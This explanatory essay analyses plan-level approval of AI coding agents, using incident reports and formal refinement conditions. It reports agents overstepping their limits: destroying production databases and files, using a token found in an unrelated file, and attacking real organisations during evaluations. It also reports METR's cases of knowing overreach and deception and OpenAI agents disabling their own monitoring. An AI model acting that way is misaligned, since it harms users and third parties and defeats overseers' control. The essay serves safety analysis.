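# When approving an AI agent's plan does not make its execution safe

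## What does an overseer approve when approving an agent's plan?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking a series of actions, choosing each one partly based on the results of earlier ones. People use agents to write software, file expenses, browse websites and manage rented servers. One task can need dozens of actions, and few people want to confirm each one. Many products therefore offer plan-level approval, in which the agent writes a short plan, a person approves it, and the agent carries it out with fewer or no interruptions. But a short plan omits details, which may include the name of a database the agent is about to delete. Whether approving the plan makes its execution safe depends on how tightly the plan constrains the agent's actions, and in current products it constrains them less than the word "approve" suggests.

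### Agents, tool calls and plans

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating until it finishes or needs to ask a person. The plan can therefore change after work has begun, even on a small office task. In Anthropic's example, an agent processes receipts from a business trip by transcribing each photo, extracting the amount and vendor, choosing an expense category and submitting the claim. If the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy, then revise its plan based on what it learns.

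Each action in the loop is a tool call, which is a single operation such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a database query or a click. The model produces text that specifies the operation, and the software around the model performs it. The execution consists of the tool calls the agent actually makes and their effects, and a trace is the record of an execution. OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, the guide to the company's coding agent, uses the near-equivalent term "thread" for the user's prompt and the model outputs and tool calls that follow.

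The overseer is whoever decides whether the agent may proceed, usually a person but sometimes another model. In the most cautious setting, the overseer approves or rejects each tool call separately. Anthropic gives an example from Claude Code, its coding agent, in which a box shows the description "Run the test suite" and the exact command `npm test`, then asks whether to proceed. The overseer there sees both a summary and the operation itself, while someone who approves a plan typically sees only the summaries.

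An abstraction is a description that covers many concrete situations by leaving out detail. "The 9:15 to York" is an abstraction because it covers any driver, rolling stock and platform. Such phrases make it practical to talk about trains, and the missing detail does no harm until someone needs it, for example to find the platform. A plan is an abstraction of executions because it lists the intended steps in less detail than the tool calls that will carry them out. Each concrete way of carrying out an abstract step is called a refinement of that step, and most steps have many refinements.

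### Forty resources and a short plan

In a hypothetical case, a company's cloud account holds 40 resources, such as databases, storage buckets and virtual servers. Twenty-eight are in production, so customers depend on them. The other 12 are accidental duplicates, created when somebody ran a set-up script twice, and they add to the bill every month. An engineer asks an agent to tidy up. The agent inspects the account and proposes a plan: list the resources in the account, delete the duplicates, and check that the website still loads. The engineer knows about the 12 duplicates, wants them gone, and approves the plan.

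Very different sequences of commands fit the words "delete the duplicates". The agent might issue 12 delete commands, each with the identifier of one duplicate, as the engineer intended. It might use a single command to delete everything whose name ends in "-2", including a production database named `orders-2`. It might pair up resources that have the same configuration and delete the older one of each pair. That would remove 12 production resources and keep their empty copies, leaving 28 resources in the account, the number the engineer expects to see. Or it might use an infrastructure tool such as Terraform, whose `destroy` command removes every resource in the tool's record. The agent might believe that the record covers only the duplicates when it covers all 40 resources. In each case the agent deletes what it takes to be the duplicates, and the engineer can't tell from the plan which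 case will occur.

### How plan modes work

Coding agents from several companies now follow the same sequence: a research phase in which the agent should change nothing, a written plan, a decision on the plan, and execution. GitHub (2026) tells users of its Copilot command-line agent to review and approve the plan, "then watch Copilot execute it." In Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the agent asks clarifying questions, studies the code and drafts a plan, which the user can edit before clicking to build.

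Despite the label "read-only", restrictions in the first phase vary, and some configurations allow changes before the user approves a plan. According to Google's *Plan Mode* page, nearly all the tools available to its Gemini CLI agent during planning are for reading and searching, and the agent can write only to plan files. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* says that its CoCo Desktop agent can run only harmless commands and read-only database queries while planning. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes looser limits. The software rejects edits to any file but the plan, but the agent can still use shell commands, which can write to files. The block on edits also doesn't apply to subagents, the helper agents that the main agent launches. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan, but in terminal sessions where the user has made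 the no-checks mode available, only an instruction to the model prevents them.

The plan is ordinary prose. When the programmer Armin Ronacher inspected Claude Code in December 2025, he found that its plan was a plain text file with no further structure (*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*). The built-in instructions were to keep it "concise enough to scan quickly, but detailed enough to execute effectively". These demands conflict, and in the cloud account concision would favour "delete the duplicates" over a list of 12 identifiers. Snowflake's plans typically have three to eight steps, along with the main findings, a way to verify the work and the three to five most important files.

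Claude Code gives the user two ways to approve a plan, which differ in how much the user will review afterwards, and a third option that sends the agent back to planning. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor before deciding. A person does not always make the decision. If a user of Jules, a Google coding agent, navigates away from a plan, it is eventually approved automatically when a timer runs out, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. Since January 2026, a second agent has critiqued the Jules plans that no human needs to check. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that this agent reduced task failures by 9.5%, but that figure does not measure how often a successful task damages something else. When Gemini CLI runs unattended, for instance inside an automated script, it approves the plan automatically and then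 carries out the steps in what Google calls YOLO mode, without stopping for permission.

### What approval unlocks

Technically, approving a plan means changing a setting. Google's *Gemini CLI planning tools* describes how this works in an agent that Google has since replaced for some users. At the end of planning, the software checks that the plan file is in the right folder and isn't empty, then shows it to the user. If the user agrees, the software switches the session to the approval mode the user picked and marks the plan as approved. The other products make the same kind of switch, but to different modes.

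| Agent and choice | Setting after approval | What that setting allows |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, "use auto mode" | Auto mode | File reads and most edits in the working folder; most other actions if a second model passes them |
| Claude Code, "manually approve edits" | Manual review | File reads; the user reviews each edit |
| Claude Code, started with permission checks off | Bypass mode | Nearly everything, with no further prompts |
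| Gemini CLI | Default or automatic edits, as the user chooses | Under automatic edits, file changes without a prompt |
| CoCo Desktop | Agent mode | File changes, full shell access and every kind of database statement |
| xAI's agent | The setting in force before planning | Whatever the user had allowed earlier, up to "always-approve" |

Approving the same plan can therefore grant very different permissions, depending on the session's settings. An engineer who approves "delete the duplicates" in Claude Code's manual setting will normally see the delete commands before they run, but one who started the session with checks turned off may see none of them.

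Approval can also change which model carries out the plan, or what context the agent has when it does. With automatic model selection, Gemini CLI drafts the plan with a stronger, slower model and implements it with a faster one. Claude Code has an optional setting that lets the user approve a plan and clear the planning conversation in the same step. If the planning agent identified the 12 duplicate resources but didn't list them in the plan, an agent that starts from the plan alone has to identify them again and may pick different ones.

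### Does the text of the plan restrict the agent?

An approved plan mostly guides the model. Snowflake says that after approval, the Build button restores full tool access, attaches the plan file "as context" and starts the agent on the steps in order. The model reads the plan as text, and a capable model will usually try to follow it, but nothing in that procedure compares a tool call with the plan before the call runs.

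Anthropic's documentation distinguishes permission rules from instructions in a prompt. The Claude Code software enforces permission rules regardless of what the model tries to do. Instructions influence what the model tries to do but don't change what the software permits. An approved plan that the model reads as text is an instruction in this sense. OpenAI similarly lists two layers of control for Codex: a sandbox that limits what commands can technically reach, and an approval policy that sets when the agent must ask for approval. The user configures both separately from any plan.

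In Claude Code's auto mode, the default for new interactive sessions, a second model reviews most consequential actions before they run. This model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, among others. To clear a blocked action, the user has to name the specific thing that makes it dangerous. Saying "you can force-push" is not enough, because it does not name the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. The classifier also applies restrictions that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but it rereads them from the transcript each time, so a restriction can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that the software enforces.

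This classifier would probably block some of the actions behind the bad outcomes in the cloud account. By default it blocks `terraform destroy` and the deletion of any stateful resource, such as a database, that the agent did not create in the session and the user did not name. But "delete the duplicates" names no resource, so on a plain reading the second rule would block the 12 correct deletions along with the wrong ones until the engineer supplied the names. The protection comes from a general list of dangerous actions, and it works by making the overseer supply a detail that the plan lacked. Anthropic warns that auto mode reduces prompts but does not guarantee safety.

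In the older side panel of Claude's extension for the Chrome browser, part of the approved plan limits what the agent may do. The plan lists the websites the agent may use, and any other site needs fresh approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. The plan also describes the agent's approach, and Anthropic promises that the agent will ask before departing from it. A program can check whether a site is on the list, but it takes judgment to tell whether a click fits the approach. The newer side panel has no plan to approve and, in its manual mode, asks about actions instead.

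### Why approve plans at all?

In its April article, Anthropic explains that Claude Code has a plan mode because prompting for every action creates friction when a task takes dozens of them, and users sometimes tune the prompts out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of single permission requests, and that most paid participants in a test let a plainly dangerous command through. The gap in rejection rates is consistent with people reading the plans. It is weaker evidence that they catch danger in them, because most single commands are routine and rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a better draft.

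A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Reading a plan once would give the users in those sessions more oversight than they have now, so careful review of every command may be the wrong comparison for plan approval.

Plans also help reviewers catch misunderstandings early. A reviewer who sees commands one at a time can accept each as reasonable and never notice that the agent is rebuilding the wrong part of the system, which a five-line plan might make obvious. Cursor acknowledges that its agent sometimes builds something other than what the user wanted, and advises undoing the changes, making the plan more specific, and running it again. That is good advice for code, where changes are easy to undo, but deleting a production database may be irreversible.

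Anthropic's main argument is that plan approval moves oversight from individual steps to the overall strategy, where, in its experience, users most want to exercise judgment. That seems right about what users want, and for a task such as designing a new feature, most of the risk may well lie in the strategy. In the cloud account, the strategy was to delete the 12 duplicates, and the engineer was right to approve it. But three of the four ways of carrying it out destroyed production resources because of how the agent picked its targets.

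## How have approved tasks ended in damage?

In February 2026, the owner of an online course platform lost his production database after agreeing only to the removal of accidental duplicates, much as in the hypothetical example of the 40 cloud resources above. In this and most other publicly recorded cases, the person agreed to something sensible, such as a cleanup or a repair, and the agent got one detail wrong, such as which database a setting pointed to or where a folder link led. Few of these people had a written plan to review. Most had agreed to a task in a sentence or two of conversation, which leaves out at least as much as a plan does.

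### The wrong record of resources

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its course platform kept two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries in a database on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, which records the resources it manages in a state file. Without that file, Terraform proceeds as though none of those resources exist yet.

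In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev (2026) describes his plan to move a second website to AWS in four stages, ending with a switch of the main domain. He calls the plan reasonable and blames how he carried it out. Claude Code advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he put both in one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

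At about 10 p.m. on 26 February, the agent ran `terraform plan`, which lists the changes Terraform would make, and then `terraform apply`, which makes them. Grigorev had recently changed computers and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform began to build the whole platform again. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, asked the agent why there were so many, and cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

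He then agreed to a cleanup in which the agent would use AWS's command-line tool to find the new resources and delete only those. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them, which sounded right to him. Meanwhile, he archived the old Terraform folder, including its state file, and copied the archive to the new computer. He pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the new resources with the old ones. He didn't notice that the agent had unpacked it, replacing the current state file with the old one. Terraform's record now listed the real course platform.

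When the agent couldn't finish the job with the AWS tool, it said it would run `terraform destroy`. It explained that removing the resources through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created them. That was a fair argument as long as the state file listed only the duplicates. But the old state file was in place, so the command deleted the database and its automatic snapshots, the private network, the load balancers and the servers.

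Grigorev paid for a higher tier of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill. The support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account, and AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The table of course answers alone had 1,943,200 rows.

He told the story again in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, and his account there differs from his post. In the interview he says he had switched off Claude Code's permission checks, and that he told the agent not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. The post mentions neither the setting nor the list. In the post he "didn't stop the agent" from running `terraform destroy`, but in the interview he remembers agreeing with the idea, and Rootly's summary calls it a command he approved.

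With the checks off, the command would run unless he interrupted it, whether or not he had consented. If he did consent, the case shows that approving an exact command can be unsafe too. He knew what a permission prompt would have shown him, but the words `terraform destroy` don't identify the resources to be destroyed, which were recorded in the state file. Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for someone to type "yes", but Grigorev's timeline describes an auto-approve command, which skips the wait. Earlier that evening, he had stopped a run after a similar list showed far more resources than he expected.

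Grigorev blames himself. He told Rootly that if he had done the work by hand, he would not have unpacked the production state file into the working folder and then run a destroy command. He now reads each Terraform plan and runs the commands himself instead of letting agents run them.

### Production systems mistaken for disposable ones

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using a Cursor agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, for what he calls a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent came across a credential that didn't match and set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the system. It used an API token, a password for programs, that it had found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane writes in *An AI Agent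 Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026) that one request then deleted the production database in nine seconds, along with the backups that Railway stored in the same volume.

Crane had approved work on staging, but nobody had approved a deletion. The token, which Crane had created for adding and removing web domains, could also delete storage, and the volume the agent deleted held production data. When asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's after-the-fact explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, though this one fits what happened.

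The agent also had instructions against destructive commands, from Cursor and from the project's own rules. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the systems that receive an agent's requests should enforce the limits.

Crane and Railway disagree about how much was lost and who was at fault. Crane wrote that PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026), reported that Railway had recovered the database and that PocketOS had all its data back. Timing explains most of this conflict. Crane published about 30 hours after the deletion, and the data came back two days after the deletion, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

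The dispute over the token is harder to settle. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and this one had the widest access available, but he concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. He says the narrower tokens limit which workspace, project or environment a program can reach, but not whether they limit what it can do there, so a token limited to the volume's project might still have been able to delete the volume.

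No one could have counted beforehand on recovering the data. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told another customer that a deletion made on 13 April through the same kind of request was immediate and permanent. Users who made the same deletion on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway extended this delay to requests from programs after the PocketOS incident. Before then, whether a deletion could be undone depended on whether the request came through the website or from a program, which few plans would mention.

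In July 2026, an agent used a production database where a scratch copy was meant to be used. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells a Reddit post by a developer who was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database, with permission to study the code, run commands and fix problems in the database's structure and content.

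The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares versions of a database's structure. For this comparison Prisma, a tool for managing databases, uses a "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds from a folder of saved instructions. The agent gave it the address of the live database as the shadow. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and started to rebuild them from an outdated folder. The site lost its user records, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools, and two tables disappeared because the old instructions didn't include them. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other copies but had to rebuild part of the site.

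The developer's permission was broad enough to cover this command, and a cautious reviewer might also have approved it. "Compare the database's structure with the saved instructions" and a command with "diff" in its name both sound as if they only read data. The damage came from one address in the command's parameters.

### Paths that led out of the folder

In September 2026 a developer reported losing about 48,000 files after he asked Claude Code to refresh a copy of his project, which analyses historical stock-option data. He had asked it to make and test fixes in the copy, called the mirror, and leave the original alone, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). Ten of the eleven tasks went well, but the last, rebuilding the mirror, led to the loss.

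An existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted the files they led to, according to the developer's analysis as summarised in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026). It ran for 103 seconds and logged 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer believes the other 48,218 were live project files.

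The deletion also damaged the local history kept by Git, the version-control system that might have restored the files, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. InternetUA reports that Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The agent told the developer straight away that it had broken something, but the script had already finished.

The story relies on one person's account. The original Reddit post has since disappeared, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (2026) calls the deletion alleged, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of its scale. If the account is accurate, the developer had stated the right boundary, and the agent's script violated it without naming any original file. "Delete the old mirror" correctly described the step. To recognize the danger, someone reading the script would have needed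 to know that the mirror contained links and how the script treated them.

In a 2025 case the mistake was easier to see. A Mac user asked Claude Code's command-line tool to clean up packages in an old code repository, and it ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. This command deletes three project folders and then everything under `~/`, the shorthand for the user's home directory. In *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a copy of the user's Reddit post, the user asked whether the loss was reversible. Claude identified the cause afterwards by finding the command in the log. A person who read the whole command before it ran could have caught the error, which was the `~/` at the end.

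Other users have described similar failures. *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, a post on Cursor's forum, describes an agent that explained a problem, asked whether to implement a fix, and got the user's approval. It then tried to delete a leftover build folder, but misplaced quotation marks split the folder's path into pieces, and the command permanently deleted about 128 GB, including most of the user's desktop. The user had backups. Of all these cases, this one comes closest to plan-level approval, because the agent proposed a fix and waited for an answer. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a user of Google's Antigravity agent reports that it misread a folder path and directed a cleanup meant for one project folder at the root of the C: drive.

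Two Tom's Hardware reports from August 2026 also describe agents deleting home directories. In *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the directory for a temporary backup and removed it. In *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the cause was a variable collision, in which a script uses one name for two different things.

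### Real systems taken for simulated ones

Sometimes an approved task causes damage because the people who approved it were wrong about a crucial detail. In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked the model to retrieve a piece of secret information from a machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. The prompts also set no limits on where to look. Anthropic and its testing partner had approved an attack inside a simulation, which was harmless only if the models couldn't reach real systems.

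In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic largely blamed the false premise. It described models that "arguably reasonably" took real systems for part of the exercise, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also faulted the models in places, noting that one continued after recognising that its target was real.

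In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. The company now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. It found that the models reasoned in a biased way, tending to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. It also found that they were reckless, meaning they were willing to take harmful actions to finish a task.

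For Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic most, the evidence came partly from replaying the incident. Researchers edited what the model had seen to make the environment look less like a simulation, then restarted it at chosen points in the transcript. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible real harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence of a real system was unambiguous. Researchers also showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident without the surrounding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model was in the middle of the task.

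The other two models Anthropic studied closely made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and concluded it was a complete replica. The model later realised its mistake and stopped, but it carried on in most replays started from points in that run.

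An overseer can also pick up the false assumption from the agent. Anthropic tested a monitoring system that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

### Mistake or overreach?

In an honest mistake, the agent acts on a false belief, and the action would have been within the agreed task if the belief had been true. In knowing overreach, the agent goes beyond what it was allowed to do, and there is evidence that it recognised this. A more specific plan might have exposed the agent's mistake to Grigorev, who would have been alarmed at once by "Destroy everything in this state file, including the production database". Extra detail gives less protection against an agent that knows about a limit and passes it anyway, since its plan may be acceptable.

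METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had listed 44 cases of overreach in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) by June 2026. All involved steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each incident on overreach, meaning how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond the intended scope, and on deception, meaning steps to avoid detection or conceal evidence. Overreach includes getting around safeguards and using resources that the agent was not meant to use. Twenty-five incidents had elements of both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

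The Terraform, Prisma and folder-path cases look like mistakes. In each, the agent was trying to do roughly what the person wanted, and nothing in the accounts suggests that it knew what it was about to destroy. The PocketOS case is harder to classify. The agent wrongly guessed that the deletion would stay within staging, but it also used a token from an unrelated file to make a deletion that nobody had requested. If it understood that the token was off limits, this resembles METR's example of an agent using resources it wasn't meant to use. The agent later said that it should have asked first, but that doesn't prove it knew at the time that the token was off limits.

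Anthropic changed its mind between July and September, which shows how difficult the classification can be even with full transcripts and access to the model. Someone with only a chat log and a missing database has much less evidence. Instructions can also contribute to the problem. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to do more than their users intended, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

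### What the public record leaves out

None of these people lost data after approving a written plan in a plan mode. The closest report concerns the phase before approval. Crane reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a "critical bug" in how Plan Mode enforced its restrictions, after an agent had deleted files and stopped programs despite explicit instructions to halt. The incidents are therefore good evidence that an agent can turn an acceptable description into a destructive command, but they are little help in estimating how often plan approval fails. Nobody knows how many similar tasks ended well, because people rarely report successful cleanups.

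The sources are also skewed. Individual users report sudden, conspicuous losses, and the press repeats some of their stories with no confirmation beyond the original post. Companies report what they find and choose to publish. Of METR's 44 incidents, 18 came from its own tests, 2 were shared anonymously by companies and 24 came from public documents. Of those 24, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. METR's 44 incidents don't include Grigorev's case or Crane's. Claude appears in most of the incidents above, but that may reflect how many people use it and how much Anthropic discloses, as well as how the models behave.

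METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, cites a September 2026 Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Those episodes cover many kinds of unexpected behaviour, so the figure is little help in estimating how many approved tasks caused damage.

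The cause of an outage may be disputed even when the outage is public. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a series of failures at Amazon in early 2026. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and attributed that one to an engineering team's error that the company's systems had allowed to spread too far. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the *Financial Times* had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. CNBC reported that the reference disappeared from the document before the meeting where staff were to discuss it.

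## Under what conditions does a safe plan guarantee a safe execution?

In most of the incidents above, someone agreed to a task that sounded harmless and the agent carried it out harmfully. Researchers who verify hardware and software proved decades ago how a simple description of a system must relate to a detailed one for a safety claim about the simple description to hold for the detailed one. For plans, that means meeting four conditions. An approval that meets all four is sound, meaning that every execution it permits is safe.

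### Two descriptions and a map

A transition system has a set of states, one or more starting states, and a set of steps that lead from one state to another. The concrete transition system describes the real situation. In the cloud account example, with 28 production resources and 12 accidental duplicates, a concrete state records which of the 40 resources still exist. Even this simple description has 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 trillion. A step is any change that can occur, whether the agent, a colleague or an automatic process causes it.

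The abstract transition system describes the plan. Its states contain only what the plan mentions, and its steps are the ones the plan allows. A map, α, assigns to each concrete state s the abstract state α(s) that describes it. Suppose the plan tracks only how many duplicates are left. Then α counts the duplicates and ignores everything else, which reduces 1.1 trillion concrete states to 13 abstract ones, numbered from 12 down to 0. State 0 covers about 268 million concrete states, one for every combination of production resources that could still exist, and the engineer wants only one of those concrete states.

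Each system also has bad states. A concrete state is bad if any production resource is missing. An abstract state is bad if it counts as harm in the plan's own terms.

### The four conditions and the proof

1. Start match: the real starting state s₀ maps to a state α(s₀) in which the plan can start.
2. Step coverage: for every concrete step from s to s′ that can occur, either α(s′) equals α(s) or the plan allows a step from α(s) to α(s′).
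3. Harm visibility: if s is bad, then α(s) is bad.
4. Plan safety: the plan's own steps never lead from one of its starting states to a bad abstract state.

If all four conditions hold, no execution can reach a bad concrete state. The proof starts with an arbitrary execution whose states are s₀, s₁, …, sₙ.

1. The plan can start in α(s₀), by start match.
2. If the plan can reach α(sᵢ), it can also reach α(sᵢ₊₁), by step coverage. The concrete step either left the abstract state alone or matched a step that the plan allows.
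3. By induction from lines 1 and 2, the plan can reach α(sₙ), however long the execution is.
4. So α(sₙ) is not bad, by plan safety.
5. If sₙ were bad, α(sₙ) would be bad too, by harm visibility. So sₙ is not bad.

The proof assumes nothing about the agent's skill or intentions, but it requires all of the conditions. The recorded incidents show what happens when conditions are not met.

Line 1 of the argument fails without start match, meaning that the execution starts in the state the plan assumes. The prompts for Anthropic's cybersecurity tests described a starting state with no internet access, but the real tests started with access. A safety argument about the tests as described therefore did not apply to the real ones.

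Line 2 of the proof fails without step coverage, because a single uncovered step can leave the execution in a state that the plan can never reach. In the Prisma case, a step that compares two database structures should not change any tables, but the command emptied 22 of them.

Without plan safety, line 4 fails. If the agent in the cloud account had proposed deleting all 40 resources and rebuilding 28 of them from the set-up script, the plan itself would delete production partway through. A reviewer has a fair chance of noticing this, because plan safety concerns only the plan, while the other three conditions concern how the plan relates to the world.

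Line 5 fails without harm visibility. In the case of the 48,000 lost files, a plan to delete and rebuild the mirror could have described the mirror correctly at every step while the live project disappeared, because the plan did not represent the live project.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a safe execution. An agent with permission to delete everything may still delete exactly the right 12 resources, giving the engineer a good result that was not guaranteed.

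### The conditions in the cloud account

The start match condition holds in the cloud account because the engineer is right that there are 12 duplicates and that production is complete. Whether the other conditions hold depends on what the plan tracks.

Suppose the plan's abstract state includes only the number of duplicates left, and the plan allows that number to fall. The 12 correct deletions take the count from 12 to 0, but so do `terraform destroy` and a command that deletes everything whose name ends in "-2". Deleting the older resource of each pair removes 12 production resources and leaves the count at 12. Step coverage permits this too, because the abstract state has not changed. All four executions match the plan, and three of them destroy production resources.

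Harm visibility is the problem here because state 0 covers both the outcome the engineer wants and the outcome in which nothing is left. If state 0 counts as acceptable, harm visibility fails, but if it counts as bad, plan safety fails because the plan is meant to reach state 0. Relabelling the other states doesn't help, since production could be incomplete at any count.

The loss becomes visible if the plan also records whether production is intact. There are now 26 abstract states, and the 13 in which production is not intact are bad. Plan safety also holds, because the plan only removes duplicates. But step coverage now fails, because the agent's credentials let it delete `orders-2`, which takes the account from "intact" to "not intact", and the plan contains no such step.

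Adding the missing step to the plan would restore step coverage, but the plan would then contain a route to harm, so plan safety would fail. The remaining option is to change the concrete system so that the step cannot occur, for instance by giving the agent a credential that can delete only the 12 duplicates. If one command can delete any combination of the 40 resources, only 4,095 combinations contain just duplicates, and the restriction must block the other 1.1 trillion or so, which include at least one production resource.

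| What the plan tracks | Step coverage | Harm visibility | Plan safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates left, with no count treated as bad | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Duplicates left, with every count treated as bad | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Duplicates left and whether production is intact, with intended steps only | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| The same facts, with every step the agent could take | Holds | Holds | Fails |
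| The same facts, with an agent that can delete only the 12 duplicates | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The last row assumes that nobody else removes a production resource in the meantime and that the agent can't get a credential with wider permissions, as the PocketOS agent did. "Intact" also has to mean what the engineer cares about. If it means only that the 28 resources exist, a production database with all its tables emptied still counts as intact.

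### Matching every step

When start match and step coverage both hold, computer scientists say that the abstract system simulates the concrete one, because it can match every move the concrete system makes. (This is unrelated to simulated test environments.) Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, used this idea to check circuits and programs automatically. They proved that if the abstract system can start wherever the program can start, and take a step wherever the program can take one, then every path through the program maps to a path through the abstraction, so whatever holds on all abstract paths holds on all real ones.

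A very coarse abstraction can support an exact conclusion. In one example, researchers checked a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers, which was too complex to check directly. In separate checks, they replaced some of the numbers with their remainders after division by 5, 7, 9, 11 or 32. Those five remainders together determine any number below 110,880, which is more than enough for a 16-bit result, and all the checks took just under 30 minutes. But a circuit that reported an overflow every time would also have passed, because remainders don't show how large a number is. The researchers therefore used another abstraction, based on logarithms, to check the overflow signal. Similarly, a short plan can support a guarantee if it keeps the details that the safety claim depends on.

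One step of a plan may take dozens of tool calls, many of which change nothing the plan describes, so the plan must allow for such calls. *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms* (Lamport, 1996) gives the example of a digital clock with tape over its minutes. The clock becomes an hour clock, and most of its ticks leave the visible display unchanged. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) calls such steps stuttering.

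Their report, published in a journal in 1991, is about how to prove that a detailed specification correctly implements a more general one. The proof uses a refinement mapping from detailed states to general ones. The mapping must take starting states to starting states (start match) and each step to an allowed step or to no change (step coverage). It must also preserve the externally visible part of the state. Harm visibility is weaker than that requirement, because it only requires bad states to stay recognisable. A further condition covers things that must eventually happen.

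Abadi and Lamport point out that the conditions on states and steps are local, so a person or program can check them by examining states and pairs of states instead of whole executions. This is useful for agents because nobody can list their executions in advance. To check step coverage in the cloud account, the engineer needs to know what each kind of command can change, but not which commands the agent will choose.

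Verification researchers also get harm visibility more easily than overseers do. Clarke and colleagues state each claim in the terms of the abstraction and then translate it into concrete terms, so the harm in question can always be expressed in the abstraction. An overseer starts with a concrete harm they fear, such as the loss of customers' bookings, and the plan may have no term for it.

Sometimes no suitable map exists because the concrete state lacks information that the plan depends on. For example, whether a resource in the cloud account is a duplicate depends on how it was created. If the account doesn't record which run of the set-up script created each resource, α cannot count the duplicates. Abadi and Lamport handle such cases by adding a history variable, which records past events without affecting what the system does. Here, the history variable could be a log of what each run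 created.

They proved, under three technical assumptions, that if the detailed specification implements the general one, adding variables of this kind and a related kind always makes a mapping possible. Manolios later proved a similar result without those assumptions, in a setting that represents the different ways a run could continue. So if an overseer can't connect a safe execution to its plan, the reason is more likely to be missing information than a limit of the method.

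### What might happen and what someone intends

A verifier builds an abstraction from everything a system might do, while an ordinary plan lists what somebody intends it to do. That is why adding "production intact" to the plan for the cloud account was not enough.

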